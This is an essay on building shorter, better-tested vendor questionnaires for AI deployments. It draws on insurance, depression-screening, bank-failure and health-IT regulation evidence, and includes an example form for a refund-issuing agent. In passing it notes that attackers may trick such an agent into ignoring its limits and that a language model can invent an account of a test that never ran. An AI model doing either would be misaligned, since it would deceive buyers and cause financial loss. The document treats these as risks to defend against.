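Woods and Seymour reviewed 18 studies, 11 from industry and seven from universities, that linked security measures to real incidents. Among the measures that did well repeatedly, the best was reducing the *attack surface* (the parts of a company's systems that an attacker can reach), followed by fast patching. This broadly supports Marsh McLennan's findings, although its study was one of the 18.

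Some of the strongest predictors described a company's size or exposure rather than its precautions. In a study of web-hosting companies, the number of internet addresses and domains they managed explained 71% of the variation in abuse of their networks. Dozens of security indicators explained only another 3%. An insurance study found revenue was the best predictor of claims. A buyer of AI could therefore learn a lot by asking how many people the system affects and what it can do without approval, before asking about safeguards.

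Woods and Seymour conclude that how a company implements a control matters more than whether it has the control. They also compare two ways of collecting evidence. Questionnaires can cover a whole organisation, but they take time and rely on self-reported answers. Scanning a company's systems from outside gives better data, but only about the parts that face the internet. Researchers mostly study what they can measure easily, so a control that hardly appears in the literature may still be important.

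Other researchers are more doubtful about questionnaires. *Entity-Specific Cyber Risk Assessment using InsurTech Empowered Risk Factors* (2025) argues that a question about annual spending on IT security may not get a meaningful answer, because many companies don't separate that spending from the rest of the IT budget. It favours signs that outsiders can observe, and finds that some measures based on customer reviews help predict cyber risk. Bad reviews may be a sign of poor management.

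If insurers can tell safe companies from unsafe ones, those that select customers carefully should pay out less. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) reports that over eight years, the loss ratios (claims as a share of premiums) of the best quarter of cyber insurers averaged 29% lower than the market's. It attributes this to careful selection, along with required security controls and advice to customers. Luck could explain part of the gap, especially if different insurers make up the best quarter each year. The paper acknowledges that scholars are generally sceptical that cyber insurers reduce harm.

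### Difficulty and discrimination

Claims can identify useful questions only after enough companies have had incidents. *Item response theory*, a method from educational and psychological testing, needs only the answers. It assumes that each respondent has some level of an underlying quality, written θ (theta), such as skill at maths or strength of security. In the common two-parameter version, the chance of a "yes" is:

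P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

The *difficulty*, b, is the level of θ at which half of respondents answer "yes". The *discrimination*, a, is how sharply the chance of a "yes" rises around that level. If discrimination is zero, the weakest and strongest companies are equally likely to answer "yes", so their answers can't be used to tell them apart.

An answer's information about θ is a² × P × (1 − P). It is greatest when P is one-half, because the reader then can't guess the answer. Suppose security has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and two questions both have a discrimination of 1.5. Difficulties of −2.6 and 1.1 would give them "yes" rates close to those for configuration settings and fast patching. For a very weak company, at −2.6, the easy question gives about 65 times as much information as the hard one, and the reverse is true for a strong company, at 1.1.

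A short form should therefore have most of its questions near the level of difficulty where the buyer's decision changes. A buyer who only wants to screen out dangerous vendors needs easy questions that a few vendors fail, while a buyer choosing the best of several good vendors needs harder ones.

Item response theory can also help find questions that repeat each other. It assumes that once we know θ, the answer to one question doesn't help us predict the answer to another. *Screening for depression in primary care* used a simpler version, Rasch analysis, in which every item has the same discrimination. It found that two items on a standard depression questionnaire broke the independence assumption and might be redundant when used with the other seven.

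But θ is whatever the answers have in common. As with a reliable score, that may be the quality of the vendor's compliance department rather than safety, so the designer still has to compare the scores with incidents or inspections.

### Nine questions cut to four

Medical researchers have tested shortened questionnaires against an outside criterion. The PHQ-9, a widely used depression questionnaire, has nine items, each scored from 0 to 3 by how often the patient has had a symptom. *Personalized PHQ-9 test length using probability density estimation* describes how researchers used item response theory and answers from 7,850 people in 20 studies to cut it to four items.

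| | Nine items | Four items |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 76.1% | 78.8% |
| Specificity | 86.6% | 83.7% |
| Depressed people found, out of 100 | 76 | 79 |
| False alarms among 900 others | 121 | 147 |

The last two rows assume that 100 people in a group of 1,000 are depressed. The short form correctly identifies three more of them but wrongly flags 26 more people who aren't depressed, so it isn't clearly better or worse. It has fewer than half as many questions. Scores on the two forms had a correlation of 0.92, but some of that is automatic because the nine-item form includes all four items from the short form. Researchers later tested the short form on 34,698 people in 75 studies.

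The long form's accuracy varies between sets of studies. *Prevalence Estimation Using a Depression Screening Tool* cites a pooled analysis of 44,503 people in which the nine-item form's sensitivity and specificity were both 85%, judged against one type of diagnostic interview. That sensitivity is nine points higher than in the table, a bigger difference than between the long and short forms.

An even shorter form has only two of the items. In *PHQ-9 and PHQ-2 for Screening Depression in Chinese Rural Elderly*, its sensitivity and specificity were both 90% with a cut-off of 3 or more. Lowering the cut-off to 1 or more raised the sensitivity to 97% but reduced the specificity to 67%. The choice of cut-off can therefore change a short form's results as much as the choice of questions.

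The same two items did worse in South Africa. *The validity of the Patient Health Questionnaire for screening depression* tested them on patients with chronic illnesses. A random depressed patient scored higher than a random patient without depression 76% of the time on the two items, compared with 85% on the nine-item form. A short form that works well for one group may need retesting before it is used with another. For AI, that could mean testing a short questionnaire separately on medical software and customer-service chatbots.

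Another option is to ask a few questions first and ask the rest only if the answers cause concern. *Sequential screening for depression in humanitarian emergencies* simulated this with answers from 135 people in a Syrian refugee camp in Greece. Everyone would answer two questions, and only people who scored 2 or more would answer the other six. This would have identified 89% of the people whom the full eight-question form classified as depressed, with no additional false alarms, and a quarter of respondents would have skipped the other six questions.

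In the simulation, though, people didn't know that their first two answers would decide whether they got six more questions. In real use, respondents could learn this, as people in household surveys learn to say "no" to avoid follow-up questions. A vendor would have an even better reason to give reassuring answers to the first few questions.

### Simple predictors of bank failure

Financial regulators have also had to choose between simple and complicated measures of risk. *Taking uncertainty seriously* (Aikman, Galesic and colleagues, 2021) looked at 116 large banks in 25 countries at the end of 2006. It counts 42 of them as having failed by the end of 2009, including many that survived only because governments rescued them.

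One simple measure is the *leverage ratio*, a bank's capital divided by its total assets. A more complicated one, the risk-weighted ratio, gives safer assets less weight in the total. The leverage ratio predicted failure better, even though it treats a government bond the same as a business loan, which is usually riskier. With a cut-off of about 4.15%, it flagged 74% of the banks that failed and 35% of those that survived, a gap of 39 percentage points. The best cut-off for the risk-weighted ratio gave a gap of only about 22 points.

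Aikman and colleagues also built a decision tree with four questions, asked in order:

1. Is the leverage ratio below 4.1%? If so, flag the bank.
2. Is the bank's stock-market value below 16.8% of its risk-weighted assets? If so, flag it.
3. Does the bank have less than about $177 billion in funding from markets and other institutions? If so, clear it.
4. Are its loans less than 1.4 times its deposits? If so, clear it. If not, flag it.

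The tree caught 82% of the failed banks, but it also flagged half of the survivors. If false alarms and missed failures matter equally, the leverage ratio alone did better. Aikman and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that a regulator may care more about catching failures than avoiding false alarms, and that a regulator who relied on one number would miss other dangers and give banks an easy target to manipulate.

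They also compared trees with logistic regression, a standard statistical model that gives every indicator a weight. They built both on a random 70% of the banks and tested them on the other 30%, repeating this 1,000 times. Neither method was clearly better. With four indicators, the regression beat trees built by an algorithm but not the tree based on the researchers' judgement. With three, the algorithm's trees tended to do better than the regression.

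A standard formula explains how a method that ignores information can keep up:

prediction error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is the error from using a rule that is too simple. Variance is the error from fitting a rule too closely to the cases available, and noise is the error that no rule can remove. A long form with a separate weight for every answer has little bias, but its variance can be large, as in the earlier calculation with 20 safe and 20 unsafe deployments. With enough reliable data, the more complicated method should predict better.

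The evidence for simplicity has weaknesses. Aikman and colleagues chose the tree's four indicators because they had done well in the same crisis, so even the tests on the remaining 30% of banks weren't entirely independent. They note that the leverage ratio worked less well for American banks, which already faced a legal limit on it, much as security questions became less predictive once insurers began to require the controls. They also cite Buckmann and colleagues (2021) on how indicators that do poorly alone can still add information when combined with better ones.

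A short list can also miss a danger that none of its questions cover. The American bank Wachovia passed the first question with a leverage ratio of 5.6%, and it passed the second as well. It had too much market funding to pass the third, but it passed the fourth because its loans were only 1.21 times its deposits, so the tree did not flag it. None of the four questions asked about the risky subprime mortgages that contributed to its downfall.

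## Building and testing a short form for AI deployments

In the studies of cyber insurance, depression and bank failure, researchers knew the outcomes before they chose their questions. An organisation buying an AI system rarely has that information. It may have a few dozen completed questionnaires and no incident traced to a particular answer. It can still build a shorter form, but it has to choose most of the questions by thinking about the decision it needs to make, and then check some of the answers.

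### Too few incidents to learn from

When incidents are rare, an analyst needs data on many deployments to learn which questions matter. Suppose the answer to a question is "no" for half of all deployments, and those deployments have twice the incident rate of the others, a signal strength of 2. If 9.6% of all deployments have an incident in a year, as in Marsh McLennan's first study, the analyst needs about 660 deployments for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If only 1% have an incident, she needs about 7,000.

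By the time she has a year of data, the products will have changed. Anthropic published system cards for three successive versions of Claude Fable between June and November 2026, so a vendor's answer from June may describe a model the vendor no longer uses.

Nobody knows how many AI deployments there are, either, and a count of incidents means little without that number. Suppose a database lists 40 incidents involving customer-service agents and 10 involving medical software. If there are 20,000 deployments of the agents and 500 of the medical software, the medical software has ten times the incident rate.

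When medical researchers lack totals, they often compare people who have a disease with similar people who don't. A regulator could do the same for AI. Suppose it finds 60 deployments that had incidents, 36 of them without outside testing, and 120 similar deployments that had no incidents, 36 of them also without outside testing. The odds of lacking outside testing are 36 to 24 in the first group and 36 to 84 in the second, a ratio of 3.5. When incidents are rare, that ratio is close to the signal strength. The regulator would need answers that vendors wrote before the incidents, because a vendor may describe its testing differently just after one.

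This kind of comparison doesn't work for a catastrophe that has never happened. If 1,000 deployments run for a year without one, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000.

### Substitutes for outcomes

Public databases of AI incidents rely heavily on news reports, so they overrepresent well-known companies and publicly visible harms. A chatbot that insults a customer is more likely to appear than one that miscalculates refunds. Vendors that monitor their systems closely also find more incidents. If they report those incidents, a question about monitoring could get a signal strength below 1, and a buyer who relied on that number would drop one of her best questions.

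Results from outside tests are available before anything goes wrong, and testers can repeat the tests on each new version. But the tests usually cover the model rather than the buyer's use of it. Questions chosen because they predict test scores will also miss any danger that the testers didn't look for.

Enforcement actions depend on where regulators look and what they can prove. Medicare, the US health insurance programme mainly for older people, is running a pilot in six states in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In the first three months, officials sent compliance demands to four of the six AI vendors, according to Nonalgorithmic's blog post *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), which discusses records the Electronic Frontier Foundation obtained through a lawsuit. The problems included apparently inaccurate denials, but also late decisions and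 an unfinished web portal. A buyer who counted all of these as safety failures would end up choosing questions that predict late decisions.

A more promising measure in the same records is how often people overrule the software. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and the figure rose to 84% after clinicians' review, so clinicians approved about 58% of the requests that the AI hadn't. A buyer could collect figures like these within weeks of starting a pilot. They need careful reading, though, because a vendor may deliberately set its software to pass doubtful cases to a person. And if clinicians see only the requests that the software didn't approve, nobody will notice the wrong approvals.

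Experts can rank questions about dangers that haven't occurred yet, but they may also repeat conventional wisdom. Most security specialists would presumably have put multifactor login near the top of Marsh McLennan's list, where the individual questions about it did badly. But the decision tree that Aikman and colleagues built partly from their own judgement held up well against statistical models with only 116 banks to learn from. Buyers of AI systems have even less data, so they will have to rely heavily on expert judgement. A question that experts rank highly and that also predicts how often staff overrule the system is a safer choice than one that meets only one of these tests.

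### How strong an answer has to be

A buyer without outcome data can still calculate how informative an answer must be to change her decision. In the earlier example, she gained 1 unit from approving a safe deployment and lost 5 from approving an unsafe one, and 10% of deployments were unsafe. She should approve a deployment only if its risk is below one in six, or about 17%. To raise her estimate of the risk from 10% to that level, a "no" must be at least 1.8 times as common among unsafe deployments as among safe ones. If her experts don't think a question meets that ratio, its answer can't change the decision by itself, although several weaker answers together might.

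When the stakes are higher, she needs a different kind of question, one whose answer can reassure her enough to approve. If an unsafe deployment would cause a loss of 50 units, she should approve only when the risk is below about 2%, so at 10% she would refuse by default. To change that decision, a "yes" would have to be 5.6 times as common among safe deployments as among unsafe ones. Even the question about outside testing isn't strong enough, since a "yes" lowers the risk only to 2.7%. She needs several questions that an unsafe vendor would struggle to answer convincingly, and they shouldn't all measure the same thing.

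### From a long list to a short one

The buyer can begin by writing, next to each question on the old form, an answer that would make her refuse the system, add a condition or investigate further. If she can't think of one, she can cut the question.

She can also remove questions that every vendor answers the same way, but she should be more careful with those that a few vendors answer differently. The rare "no" about configuration settings was the strongest warning in Marsh McLennan's study. If every vendor makes the same promise, she can move it into the contract, where it still binds the vendor but doesn't take up the reader's time.

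Many of the remaining questions will need rewriting. "Do you test the system?" invites a "yes". A better version is "When was the last test, what failed, and what changed?" A vendor that has never run a test would have to invent a date and a failure, and the buyer could check both. If the vendor says nothing failed, the buyer should find out how hard the test was. These questions take longer to answer, so 30 of them may be more work than 100 tick-boxes. A language model can also write a plausible account of a test that never happened, so the buyer should ask for evidence that predates the form, such as a dated report or a system log.

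Detailed questions can wait until the stakes or an earlier answer justify them. Vendors can learn to answer in ways that avoid follow-up questions, so it's safer to base the follow-ups on a fact the buyer controls, such as whether she plans to give the system access to payments. Two founders of SecureOS, which sells vendor-assessment software, argue in an article for ISACA, an association for IT auditors and security professionals, that standard questionnaires assess a vendor's general security and not the risk from a particular use. Their example is a marketing tool, which is much less dangerous when it stores anonymised data than when it holds personal records. They give no data of their own to support the approach, and they have a product to sell, but the example is sound. They also point out that organisations often approve a vendor for one use and then expand it without a new assessment,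 so buyers should use the form again whenever the system gets new powers.

Since random checks are more likely to catch a given lie on a short form, a smaller penalty is enough to deter it. Suppose the buyer checks two random answers from each vendor, and a check always exposes a lie. To deter a lie, the penalty would have to be more than three times what the vendor would gain from it on an eight-question form, and about 149 times the gain on a 300-question form.

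Somebody also has to be responsible for the form and review each question on a set date. A question is no longer useful when nearly every vendor gives the approved answer, or when the random checks often contradict what vendors wrote.

Before switching to the short form, the buyer can test it on past decisions. She gives colleagues only the answers that the short form would have collected, asks them to decide, and compares their decisions with the original ones. A disagreement may mean that a dropped question mattered, although the original decision could also have been wrong.

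### An example: an agent that can issue refunds

Suppose an online retailer wants to use a customer-service agent that can read customers' accounts and issue refunds. The form below is an unvalidated example, and nobody has tested its questions against incidents.

| Question | Answer that blocks release | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| What is the most the agent can pay out without a person's approval, per refund and per day? | Only the agent's instructions set the limit | Payment-system settings, and a test refund that the system rejected for exceeding the limit |
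| When did someone last try to trick this version into making a wrong payment? What worked, and what changed? | Never, or an attack worked and still does | Dated report with the number of attempts, and the results of a retest |
| How does the agent confirm who a customer is before it sends money or changes payment details? | It relies on what the customer types in the chat | Live demonstration on a test account |
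| When did staff last shut the agent down, how long did it take, and what happened to unfinished payments? | Never, or payments continued afterwards | Timed log of the shutdown |
| Can staff trace each refund back to the conversation and data that led to it? | No, or the agent can alter the records | Full records for five refunds that the retailer picks from the pilot |
| Who reviews refunds and refusals, and how many did they overturn last month? | Nobody reviews them | Log of reviewed and overturned decisions |
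| What incidents involving money or customer data has the product had in the past year, at any customer? | The vendor won't say, or hasn't fixed the cause of a serious one | Incident register, and a call to a customer that the retailer chooses |
| Which outside models and services does the agent use, and what happens when one of them changes? | A supplier can change the model without a new test | List of versions, and the test results from the last change |

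Suppose the vendor answers the first question by saying it has told the agent never to refund more than $200. That answer blocks release, because someone who tricks the agent may get it to ignore its instructions. If the agent handles 2,000 conversations a day and refunds $200 in each, the retailer could in theory lose $400,000 a day. The retailer can fix this by having its payment software enforce the $200 limit and cap total refunds at $5,000 a day. If staff would notice a problem within two days, the most the retailer could lose in wrong refunds is $10,000, however badly the model behaves. With the loss capped, the retailer might reasonably accept a less thorough answer about attacks on the payment function.

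The cap doesn't protect customers' data, and the form has other gaps. For example, it has no question about whether the agent refuses refunds more often to customers who write poor English. Whoever reviews the refusals might notice such a pattern, but a retailer worried about it should add a question.

### One official form shortened, another withdrawn

Buyers in England's health service use the Digital Technology Assessment Criteria (DTAC) to check health software, including AI tools that help doctors make decisions. According to NHS England's *Digital Technology Assessment Criteria (DTAC)*, the version introduced in February 2026 has 25% fewer questions. NHS England wanted to make the process simpler and less demanding for suppliers and health organisations, so it removed questions that suppliers already answer on other forms.

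Removing duplicate questions is the safest cut because the answers still exist, though the buyer has to look for them in another document. NHS England also tells buyers not to write their own versions of the form. This could save suppliers more work than the 25% cut, because a supplier with 50 customers can fill in one form instead of 50 slightly different ones. Buyers can still ask about anything DTAC doesn't cover.

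NHS Innovation Service's *Updated NHS England Digital Technology Assessment Criteria (DTAC) form and guidance* (2026) says the update simplifies the process "while maintaining patient safety". NHS England's guidance gives no data on whether answers or purchasing decisions have improved. NHS England launched a survey in 2025 to measure the effect of the changes, but HTN's *NHSE launches evaluation of digital technology assessment criteria* (2025) describes questions about people's understanding and experience of the process, which could improve even if suppliers still give wrong answers.

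The US health department went further and proposed to abolish a form. From January 2025, developers of certified health-record software had to give users 31 facts about each predictive tool they supplied, such as how they had tested it and its known risks. The department's health-technology office, ASTP/ONC (2025), proposed removing this requirement in December 2025, in a package of changes called HTI-5. It wrote that it had no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had accessed any of the information in these model cards. It had estimated that transparency could save up to $3 billion over ten years by helping hospitals choose better tools for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, but it now believed that such benefits weren't appearing.

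The office also argued that the rule was unfair to developers of certified software, because many of their competitors didn't have to comply. And it cited a 2025 executive order on removing barriers to AI.

The evidence about whether people read the cards is weak. The cards had been available for less than a year, and a hospital committee that read one would have had little reason to say so publicly. The claim that clinicians lacked the time or technical background to use the cards came from software developers, who bore the cost of writing them. The developers could probably have counted how often users opened the cards, and the office could have asked for those figures before deciding.

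Nonalgorithmic reports that most public comments opposed the change, and that some commenters said the office was focusing on clinicians at the bedside when the real readers were the hospital staff who choose and oversee software. The California Attorney General (2026) compared the cards to nutrition labels, and HealthLeaders quotes him calling them "one of the most significant guardrails" at the federal level.

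The office had proposed removing 34 of its 60 certification criteria. *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that the office ultimately removed 14, but it still dropped the model cards. The rule takes effect on December 28, 2026. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports that the department expects to save $1.55 billion, but that figure covers the whole rule, so we can't tell from it how much the cards cost.

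The cards had only 31 items and were much shorter than most vendor questionnaires, so if nobody read them, length is unlikely to be the main reason. Abolishing them may also create more paperwork. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to demand the same 31 facts in their contracts. If 50 hospitals each do that in their own words, a developer will have to write 1,550 answers instead of 31.

### Reasons to keep a long form

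A question can be valuable even if its answer almost never changes a decision. Suppose one deployment in 10,000 would cause a disaster and lose the buyer 100,000 units. A question that reliably identified that deployment would save an average of 10 units per deployment, ten times what the buyer gains by approving a safe one. Past data would almost certainly contain no such disaster, so a buyer who chose questions only by how useful they had been in that data would drop this one.

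Long forms also create a record that investigators may need after an accident. It can include facts that nobody used when buying the system, such as which version of the training data the vendor had. Different readers also need different answers. NHS England recommends a separate expert for each of DTAC's five sections, such as a clinical safety specialist or a data protection specialist, so no one person has to absorb the whole form.

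These last two arguments support collecting many answers, but they don't require the decision-maker to read them all. The vendor could supply a full record for investigators and specialists, and the decision-maker could work from the eight answers that might block release.

Short forms are easier to game, because vendors who know the eight questions can prepare for those and neglect everything else. A buyer could keep a fixed core and add a few questions drawn at random from a larger published bank, such as CSIRO's. Vendors would then have to prepare for the whole bank, which would bring back some of the work the short form saved. The buyer also couldn't compare two vendors on questions that only one of them had answered.

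Readers may also assume that a short form covers more than it does. ASTP/ONC described this problem with the security part of its certification programme. Some people believed that developers had to hire testers to try to break into certified software, when the software only had to support basic features such as logins and different levels of access for different staff. A retailer that approves an agent based on eight answers should write down which risks it didn't assess.

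### A trial that would settle the matter

A large buyer could measure the effect of length by randomly giving half its vendors a 30-question form and the other half a 250-question form with the same 30 questions spread through it. Inspectors who didn't know which form a vendor had received would then check ten of the 30 shared answers against logs, test reports and the running system.

If 20% of answers were false on the short form and 25% on the long one, the buyer would need about 300 vendors in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. This assumes a correlation of 0.2 between errors from the same vendor, because some vendors may be careless throughout. The inspectors would have to check about 6,000 answers. At two hours each, this would take about seven people one year.

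Two additions would separate the possible causes. Before the vendors answer, the buyer could tell a random half of each group that inspectors will check their answers. If the warning reduces false answers much more than the shorter form does, the incentive to look good matters more than length. The buyer could also give some reviewers all 250 answers from the long forms and others only the 30 shared answers from the same vendors. Both sets of reviewers would decide which systems to approve, and the inspectors would independently judge which were safe. Any difference in accuracy between the two sets would come from the other 220 answers.

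NHS England is well placed to run such a trial, because it already has one standard form that manufacturers must complete. It could also compare old and new DTAC forms for the same products, which would be cheaper but might miss an effect, because the new form is only a quarter shorter. In Austria, cutting a survey by a third did not detectably change the quality of the answers. A trial that compares 30 questions with 250 would be far more likely to detect any effect.
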